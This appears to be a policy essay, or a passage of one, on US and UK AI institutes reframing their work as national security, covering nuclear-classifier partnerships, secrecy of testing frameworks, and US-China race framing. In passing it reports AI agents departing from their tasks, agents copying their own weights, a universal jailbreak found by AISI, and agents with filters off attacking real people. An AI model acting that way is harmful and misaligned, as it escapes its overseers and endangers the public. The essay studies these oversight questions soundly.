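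The first explanation also has some support. The memorandum goes beyond hacking and gives security agencies partnerships and test methods that a civilian institute might have handled. Some officials saw the order as duplicating CAISI's work, and duplication was easier because the two jobs had the same description. The NSA could not easily have claimed the work of an institute whose mandate was, say, to protect consumers from faulty AI, but the Trump administration might not have kept such an institute open in 2025.

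Britain's AISI had "security" in its name and tested Mythos in the same spring, yet it stayed in its department, kept publishing and got a larger budget. This suggests that neither the label nor the model was enough to push a civilian institute aside. AISI started with much more money than CAISI and had an interim director from GCHQ, so ministers worried about hacking already had people they trusted at the institute. The British government also had no feud with Anthropic.

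Mythos therefore probably explains why and when the NSA became involved, but not why CAISI ended up with so small a part. That seems to have more to do with CAISI's tiny budget, its lack of a legal footing and the rivalries around the president than with its mandate. The national-security label may have made CAISI's work easier for other agencies to take over, but a well-funded institute established by statute might have kept much more of that work under the same label.

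## What did access to intelligence agencies add?

Security agencies know things about weapons and attackers that AI companies can't find out for themselves. The clearest public product of that knowledge is a filter that flags attempts to learn how to build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic made it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons. The work began in April 2024, when the British and American institutes both still had "safety" in their names. That timing counts against the strongest form of the survival argument, which holds that work on catastrophic risk needed the security label to win the agencies' cooperation.

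### Why some tests need a security partner

OpenAI reported that when it tested its o1 model, it could not properly assess some steps in making a nuclear weapon because it had used no classified or restricted information. It believed from unclassified evidence that o1 could not give meaningful help, but thought a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

Intelligence about attackers also helps show how much danger a model adds, which depends on what people could already do without it. If a criminal group already has a tool for breaking into power stations, a model that writes a similar tool changes little for that group, though it may help less skilled ones. An agency that watches the group knows what it has, while a company mostly has to guess. President Biden's security memorandum of October 2024, reproduced in *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*,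 therefore asked for tests of AI models for nuclear risks that could draw on classified information about threats. It gave the Department of Energy 120 days to develop the tests, mainly through NNSA and in coordination with the American institute and the NSA.

The law is a further obstacle. Most secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but American law treats nuclear weapons differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* traces the system to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and created the category "Restricted Data". Under the federal rules in the eCFR, this category covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material for energy, unless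 the government has removed the data from the category.

PolicyRisk describes such information as "born classified", meaning that the law protects it from the moment it exists, even if no official has ever seen it. Private organisations can get access only under a permit, and the rules in Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* also cover people who might generate such data. A company that hired physicists to write an exam on warhead design could therefore create an answer sheet that was Restricted Data, even if the physicists had worked only from public books. NNSA's staff can write and mark that exam because they already hold the answers lawfully.

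### How secret knowledge became a filter

The test questions could not leave the government, so Anthropic had to bring the model to the testers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a top secret environment, and Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. It did not disclose the findings.

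According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, after a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

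Checking the classifier was difficult because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore invented test prompts, guided by examples from NNSA. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated this after each round of changes.

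In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed weapons prompt. Because the classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts but mislabelled only 3.8% of all prompts, about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) concerned weapons. If there were 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

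Even a low false-positive rate matters when nearly everyone asking about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects, 100 of them are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

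When the classifier ran on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic identified these false alarms after a second system summarised several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is a fair test of whether it works, but it doesn't show how many real attempts there were.

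AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises the criticism of Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety. She considers the promise to stop Claude helping with a bomb a magic trick and security theatre, because a model that never saw nuclear secrets can't reveal them. She may underestimate what a capable model could piece together from public sources. The classifier can also identify a dangerous user whether or not Claude knows anything useful. But the results of NNSA's tests are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier dealt with a serious danger or was a precaution against a small one.

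Anthropic could not have written NNSA's list itself, because that required knowing which details matter. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters. This collaboration is the best evidence that access adds something, though the partner was a nuclear weapons agency, not an intelligence agency.

### What TRAINS contributes

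The TRAINS taskforce gives CAISI regular contact with many agencies at once. It grew after its founding, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST. Members lend the taskforce their expertise and technical equipment. The founding laboratories included the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

CAISI and its partners often test models with reduced safeguards or none, because a refusal shows how well the safeguards work but not what the model could answer without them. Anyone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model will have access to all of those answers. CAISI's agreements allow classified tests, in which an expert with a security clearance can compare the model's answers with the correct ones.

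This arrangement depends on the developers' goodwill, and NIST says only that they supply such models "frequently". *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements in May 2026, so it was unclear what rules governed how a model without safeguards was stored and returned. Such a model needs careful handling. In AISI's cyber incident that July, the agents that attacked real people were running with some safety filters switched off.

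Classified work has become more practical. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret and Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). It was the first with agency-wide authorisation to do so, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA intends it for the Genesis Mission, a government programme on AI in science, but similar systems could make it easier to test commercial models against secret material.

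Some dangerous subjects need less secrecy. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, chosen by experts and reviewed by people with doctoral-level training. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, while the best reached 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in advance, but neither Scale nor CAISI appears to have needed state secrets to write them.

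### The British partners

Britain's AISI had two main security partners, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. In his February 2025 letter, Kyle wrote that AISI was "building on the expertise" of the centre and also working with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider national security community.

The letter describes these relationships but reports no results from them. It is hard to tell how much the centre contributed to the cyber findings AISI has since published. AISI had strong scientists of its own and might have produced much the same findings without GCHQ's help. The defence laboratory's contribution is even less visible, as one would expect if it concerned weapons.

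### Results and claims of partnership

Anthropic and American intelligence agencies jointly tested Claude Mythos on classified government systems through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws within hours, in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had made a stronger claim, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a flaw quickly does not mean the model could exploit it in that time.

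Only the government could have authorised this test, because nobody else can let a model examine classified networks. If the agencies fixed the flaws, the benefit was considerable, but neither Warner nor the official is reported to have said whether they did.

The Commerce Department's order that June on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did change a release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic thought the government's concern about a possible security problem did not justify the order. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also objected, arguing that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The government could have used export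 controls without any testing partnership, though, and the public accounts don't trace the decision to a joint test.

A more modest product came in October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI agents that act without instruction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the central distinction is between ordinary cyber incidents, in which the computer system is the target, and what the agencies call control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble. The definition covers only agents that depart from their task on their own. It excludes agents that an outsider has tricked with hidden commands, because their actions count as instructed.

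In voluntary guidance, the agencies advise developers to assume that agents will find gaps in their defences, to guard against agents copying their own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to resume work after an incident only once it is contained. The NSA helped write this guidance on loss of control, a subject that NIST left off its list when it founded TRAINS. How much the NSA contributed is harder to judge. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document draws on established cybersecurity guidance and CAISI's experience of testing models.

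Other announcements show only that AI companies and the government were working together. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to make its models available to about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories, including some who work on nuclear security. The deal was mostly about how the laboratories would use AI, though OpenAI staff with security clearances would review some uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies in the government's new testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive called the review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", but neither the company nor the government had to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework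 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

| Partnership | Public result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic on nuclear weapons | A classifier in use | Anthropic's own test figures |
| Intelligence agencies and Anthropic on Mythos | Flaws reported in classified systems | One unnamed official and a second-hand account |
| CAISI, the NSA and CISA on rogue agents | Ten published practices | Voluntary, and the NSA's share is unclear |
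| TRAINS | Growth in membership | No findings in NIST's announcements |
| AISI with the defence laboratory and GCHQ | A minister's description of joint work | No results in Kyle's letter |

### Did access depend on the new name?

The dates suggest that cooperation with security agencies did not depend on renaming the AI safety institutes. NNSA began testing Claude ten months before Kyle renamed the British institute and fourteen months before Lutnick renamed the American one. TRAINS also began before the American institute was renamed. Kyle wrote that AISI would "continue" to work with its government partners, which implies that at least some of those relationships already existed.

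In one small comparison from the months between the two renamings, the U.S. and U.K. institutes both got OpenAI's o3 model before its release, though only the U.K. institute had "security" in its name. In an account reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it gave early versions to the "U.S. AI Safety Institute" for cyber and biological tests and to the "U.K. AI Security Institute" for tests that included cyber and chemical ones.

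The early partnerships did involve a security subject, nuclear weapons, which was already NNSA's responsibility. An institute that wanted to work on bias would probably have had less to offer such an agency, whatever the institute was called. So the evidence counts against the need for a new label, but not against the broader claim that presenting work as national security helps win these agencies' cooperation.

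Supporters of the label can reply that forming a partnership is easier than keeping one through a change of government. In November 2024, Axios said it was unclear whether the testing partnerships would survive Trump's return. They did, and TRAINS kept growing. The reply is fairly strong for TRAINS, because the taskforce depended on an institute that might well have closed in 2025 if it had refused to change.

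It is much weaker for the nuclear work. The pilot was due to end in February 2025, but a year of testing that began in April 2024 would have lasted until about April 2025. NNSA therefore seems to have continued the work for some months under Trump, while the American institute was still called a safety institute. The partnership was also directly between NNSA and Anthropic, so it did not depend on the institute's name.

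In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. The nuclear partnership was not exempt from this review, even though preventing people from building nuclear weapons is clearly a matter of national security.

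By June, American intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos. They presumably wanted to know what the model could do to their systems, and that seems to have mattered more than the president's quarrel with the company.

Access still affects the earlier break-even comparison, but less than supporters of the label might hope. If access raises the value of the work by 0.10 and only a renamed institute can get it, the label scores 0.90 × 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.53, against 0.40 without the label. If an institute can get the same access under its old name, the score without the label rises to 0.40 × 1.10 = 0.44, and the label's advantage shrinks from 0.13 to 0.09. The remaining advantage comes from the assumption that the label makes the institute more likely to survive.

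## What did secrecy cost the public?

Security agencies keep their findings secret by default. As a civilian body inside NIST, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. At an agency such as the NSA, a result from a classified test is normally classified at the same level as the test until an official agrees to release it. That official is more likely to be blamed for releasing something harmful than for withholding something harmless. Most outside scientists, rival companies and congressional staff have no security clearance, so they can't check the result themselves.

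The June 2026 order classified hacking tests of the most capable models. It also lets the NSA director decide when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers, as Republican senator Ted Budd noted in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The administration went on to withhold a good deal more than the order classified.

### From May to November 2026

In May, the Commerce Department removed the announcement of CAISI's new testing agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In early June, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, so the instruction mainly kept outsiders from seeing the assessments.

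Budd objected to the halt on 26 June. He welcomed the NSA's involvement and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His reasons concerned competition more than democratic accountability. He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Both reports he cited were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The public may therefore have lost less information about American models than it first appears, because CAISI seems to have published less about them.

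The halt also had an exception. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AISI released a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser to measure how far a model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on average and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. With their safeguards off, the American models reached the most severe level of attack on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. But the institutes did not name the American models, as Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so readers could not learn from the report which American products were better at attacking a browser.

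In August the secrecy extended to the government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the morning of 4 August. Officials briefed a handful of firms later that day, telling them that the document would stay private and that a public event to promote it was planned, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

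The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to say who had taken part in a review. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

In August, the American nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions such as classified material. It asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's account of the case. Law360's *Watchdog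 Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

The science adviser's office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. The two sides agreed that month on a schedule for producing more records. Later in the autumn, however, the cyber director's office wrote to the group refusing to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No court appears to have ruled on the withheld documents by early November.

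In October CAISI helped publish the DualChem chemistry test and guidance on rogue AI agents, so the Associated Press was slightly overstating things on 8 November when it still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. But neither publication was a government assessment of a named American model, and there is no sign that CAISI had resumed publishing such assessments.

### What outsiders could no longer check

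Secrecy harms science by keeping outside researchers from finding mistakes. Tests of AI agents are easy to get wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by ABC News, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so an agent that made a serious mistake along the way could still pass. Outside researchers can spot a weakness like that if they know the test method, but not if both the method and the result are secret.

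The public had some reason to want such a check on the agencies in charge. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA, one of the three bodies designing the tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The Brennan Center also argued that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks in general. Budd had more confidence in the NSA, calling its cybersecurity expertise "world-class". Both could be right, since the order divided the work among the three agencies, but the public had no test results by which to judge any of them.

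Members of Congress also had trouble finding out what the government was doing. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the senators wanted the officials to explain within 30 days how the administration limited access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned that a "black-box" process could make American models look unreliable and push customers towards Chinese ones, and they wanted Congress to write a public framework into law.

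Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about a narrower gap. He was worried about Chinese models that produce propaganda or censor their answers. Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that CAISI should keep studying how well models can manipulate what they tell users, but that "these results are no longer being published". He also asked about CAISI's lack of a permanent director, according to a press release, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

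Officials can brief members of Congress in secret, and may have done so. But a member cannot easily ask an independent scientist to check a classified briefing, or cite it in a public hearing to explain why a bill is needed. The House calendar was also an obstacle to oversight. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, arguing that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and the Speaker had cancelled a day's votes so members could leave early.

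Hospitals, banks and other organisations that use these models lost a source of warnings. The Associated Press compared AI with cars, which the American government crash-tests, publishing the data and using it to set safety standards. A hospital choosing an AI model relies mostly on the developer's word. According to *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, independent test results can help an organisation work out, when something goes wrong, whether it set the model up badly or testers missed a fault in the model itself.

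This loss is hard to measure. Nobody has identified an accident that a CAISI report would have prevented, and CAISI's public work before June fell far short of a crash-test programme. But withholding its assessments also stopped one from developing, just as models were becoming more dangerous.

Secrecy also makes it easier to use a security finding for political purposes. The Brennan Center reports that the Commerce Department apparently restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because another company had told it of a loophole in the models' safeguards. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and a federal judge had found that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for the company was an unconstitutional abuse of power, so some people suspected retaliation. Allies of the administration denied this.

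A published technical finding might have settled much of that argument. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic had to take it offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Outsiders could not tell whether the loophole justified the restriction, so the suspicion of retaliation remained, which was unfair to the officials if they had acted honestly.

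Secrecy could hide favours as well as punishments. The Brennan Center notes that developers can appeal to Trump directly and that some have given large sums to him or to projects connected with him. If a well-connected company passed its review, outsiders could not check whether its model deserved to pass. The center's Amos Toh told the Associated Press that such important decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

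Like civil-liberties groups, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute objected. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The text of the order rules out mandatory licences, but a company that expects trouble if it ignores the government's advice may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. Firms left out of the August briefing also had to decide, without knowing the rules, whether to submit their models.

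### What does the case for secrecy cover?

A government has good reasons to keep some results from these tests secret. If testers find that a model can break into a widely used program, publishing the working attack puts every user at risk until someone fixes the flaw. Publishing a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is dangerous for the same reason. The opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire accepts this argument, and the five senators implicitly accepted it when they allowed for a classified annex.

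Secrecy may also make companies more willing to lend the government unreleased models, because their rivals and the press would not soon learn of each weakness. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up with CAISI in May 2026 while it was still publishing, and OpenAI lobbied to strengthen it. But a company that expected CAISI's most critical reports to be about Chinese models had little to fear from them.

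The British evidence is inconclusive. AISI published unflattering findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it still got to test OpenAI's newer ones. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI in September, which would support the argument for confidentiality if bad publicity was the reason, but that has not been established.

The two arguments cover some of the withheld material much better than the rest. The table gives a rough judgement on the main kinds.

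| Material | Could it help an attacker? | Would it expose a company's secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks and ways around safeguards | Yes, until someone fixes the weakness | Often |
| Test questions and answers | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Overall results for a named model | A little | Sometimes, especially before release |
| General test criteria and the definition of a "covered" model | Very little | No |
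| Names of the companies taking part | No | Barely |
| Steps in the review and who makes each decision | No | No |
| The government's legal authority | No | No |

Test questions also need to stay secret so that models cannot learn them in advance. Scale AI withheld the DualChem questions but still published the general method and the range of scores, and a government tester could do the same.

Officials also have some reason to withhold the exact threshold for a "covered" model, because a developer that knew it might tune a model to score just below it. This is a better argument for hiding the threshold than for hiding what the tests measure or what happens when a company disagrees with the result. If the framework included the threshold, officials had shown it to some of the companies best placed to exploit it.

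The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. It may have a good reason that it cannot give in public, but neither argument for secrecy justifies hiding the legal basis of the process or who has the final say. Protect Democracy asked for the legal basis. The Brennan Center had already raised the question of who decides in June, when it pointed out that nobody knew what would happen if the 30 days ran out while the government and a developer still disagreed. The government could have published a procedure for settling such disagreements without revealing how to attack anything.

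### Why did Britain go on publishing?

Adopting the word "security" did not stop AISI from reporting problems publicly. In April 2026 it tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and within six hours its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's restrictions on a wide range of requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem but that AISI could not verify the final version. The public therefore learned that the safeguards had failed and that nobody independent had confirmed the fix, neither of which would help an attacker much. OpenAI released the model anyway, since AISI had no power to stop it.

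AISI's findings also reach the public through system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI, which had fewer than a third of AISI's staff, may still have found weaknesses that it was not allowed to publicise or that the companies left out. Outsiders cannot tell whether a tester found nothing or had to keep quiet, which is bad for both CAISI and the public.

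The two institutes differ in many ways, so Britain's record alone can't show what caused the American silence. CAISI's own history is better evidence. It received its security mandate in June 2025, then published a critical report on DeepSeek that September and another in May 2026. For about a year, it treated AI as a national-security problem and still published. The instruction to stop came within days of the order that gave security agencies the lead.

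The halt therefore seems to have had more to do with the transfer of authority than with the security label, though the label may have made the transfer easier. AISI avoided such a transfer and kept publishing, but it has no independent legal status, so a British minister could probably stop its reports with an instruction much like the one CAISI received.

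## Does the framing feed a race with China?

American officials were describing AI as a contest with China years before either institute dropped the word "safety", so the new names did not start a race. They may still have made it harder to slow down. Critics say national-security framing changes what a government counts as the danger. If its aim is to protect the nation, a rival's progress becomes the threat, and a safety test that delays a model at home seems to help the rival. A government that set out to protect humanity would worry about a dangerous model wherever it was built.

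In 2026, though, the two countries agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, which is some evidence against the idea that security talk prevents cooperation.

### Why Sears thought great powers fail

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, developed the criticism most fully. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy aimed at protecting humankind. He thought that applying the usual national-security frame to threats against civilisation could make them worse.

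His doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, asked why states so often fail to act against such threats. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so macrosecuritization needs consensus among the great powers. Sears thought two stories competed for their attention. In "humanity securitization", the technology itself is the threat and the remedy is mutual restraint. In "national securitization", the threat is another state that might get the technology first, so the remedy is to stay ahead of it.

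According to Sears, the outcome depends on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups pressing each story, and what leaders believe about threats. When these conditions favour the national story, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat, and macrosecuritization fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when nobody doubts the danger. Suppose each of two countries would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The probability of one is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. A government that expects its rival to race faces an expected loss of 25 if it races too. If it stays careful, it faces an expected loss of 15 plus whatever it thinks it would lose by falling behind.

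If the loss from falling behind is 5, the government should stay careful, because its expected loss is then 20, compared with 25 if it races. If the loss from falling behind is 20, it should race. When both governments put that loss at 20 and expect the other to race, each has an expected loss of 25, although each could have had 5 if both had stayed careful. Race rhetoric can therefore do harm by making second place seem worse and by persuading each side that the other is already racing.

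### The failure to control the bomb

One of Sears's three historical cases was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

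Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Soviet Union did not want to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, as Baruch's plan required, and the Americans did not want to disarm before they could check on anyone else.

The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. In December ten members of the commission voted for a version of the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A control system was pointless without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

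The case fits Sears's conditions fairly well. The American monopoly was bound to end, which made the balance of power unstable. Many of the scientists who wanted international control lost influence to people who wanted to keep the lead. Truman and Stalin distrusted each other. It is much harder to say how far the national-security framing caused the failure, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and different language in Washington would probably not have stopped him.

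Later scholars have looked for other causes. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to ask how states adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then get stuck with it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary posted online by the same author, gives one reason, which is that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered all humanity or required extraordinary measures. On this account, that disagreement helped the national framing win. The summary suggests that people may disagree about AI in the same way.

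Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations unconvincing and ad hoc. They look instead at how people think about time, because anyone who calls a threat existential asks the audience to accept that humanity's future may be finite. If they are right, governments might fail to act on such threats even without a rival to fear.

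### From the bomb to AI

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of running one and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race could do damage even if nobody was racing, because it encourages secrecy and makes cooperation harder. A real race would add pressure to cut corners on safety and could lead to conflict.

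Six years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in his long essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity.

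Aschenbrenner did have a safety argument for moving faster. He expected the period around the arrival of superintelligence to be volatile, and thought a country with a lead of a year or two could use perhaps six months of it to make its systems safe, while a country with a two-month lead would not have that time.

Critics who drew on Sears replied that governments seldom use a lead this way. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union although the United States was ahead. A security establishment that sees a technology as essential to national survival may never feel far enough ahead to stop. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, though the critics had no proof that China and the United States could have agreed on restraint instead.

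Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then the idea that America and China were racing to build superintelligence was common in Washington, but he found little evidence that China's government had been running such a race. If he was right, Americans were speeding up in response to a rival that was mostly pursuing other goals. His argument was based on the evidence available in 2025, and American urgency could have given Chinese leaders a reason to join the race.

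In their work on safety standards for military AI, Khlaaf and West think race talk has left companies to decide which risks are acceptable and hurried unreliable systems into military use. They point out that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed his methods of risk analysis during a real nuclear arms race. Starr thought engineers should measure the risks and leave society to decide which were acceptable. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life.

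They also think this could defeat its own purpose, because China could exploit flaws in systems that America adopted too quickly. Starr's example supports their view that a country can compete without abandoning its limits. But a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon would have reason to prefer lighter checks even without a foreign rival, so talk of a race may be partly an excuse for loosening checks that would have been loosened anyway.

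Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted how often themes appeared together in the twenty-five American texts they studied, which gives a rough picture of how the language is used.

| Theme | Appears with "regulation" | Appears with "militarization" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 66 times | 27 times |
| Threat | 7 times | 11 times |
| Catastrophic | 19 times | Never |
| Adversary | Once | 18 times |

Sears would have expected this pattern. Writers tended to discuss regulation when they discussed catastrophe, and armies when they discussed adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found that American technical and scientific organisations mostly described AI as a danger to humanity, while government bodies were more concerned with the nation. But the sample is small, and one long report by a national-security commission may account for many of the military passages. The counts also can't show whether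 the language changed anybody's policy.

### When rivals protect themselves by cooperating

National-security officials have often negotiated limits on dangerous weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. In 1972 they signed an agreement to prevent collisions and provocations between their navies, and naval officers did much of the negotiating. The two sides still regarded each other as enemies, but both wanted to avoid starting a war by accident.

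Another of Sears's cases, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, also owed something to national-security reasoning. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, after a review by his security officials. They saw limited military value in the weapons, and a poorer country might have copied them cheaply. The treaty banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological-weapons programme after signing it.

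These cases suggest that Sears opposes the two stories too sharply. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), a study of nuclear risk, treats national and existential security as distinct but often intertwined, since a state cannot survive the collapse of civilisation. An official who cares only about American lives still has good reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill Americans along with everyone else.

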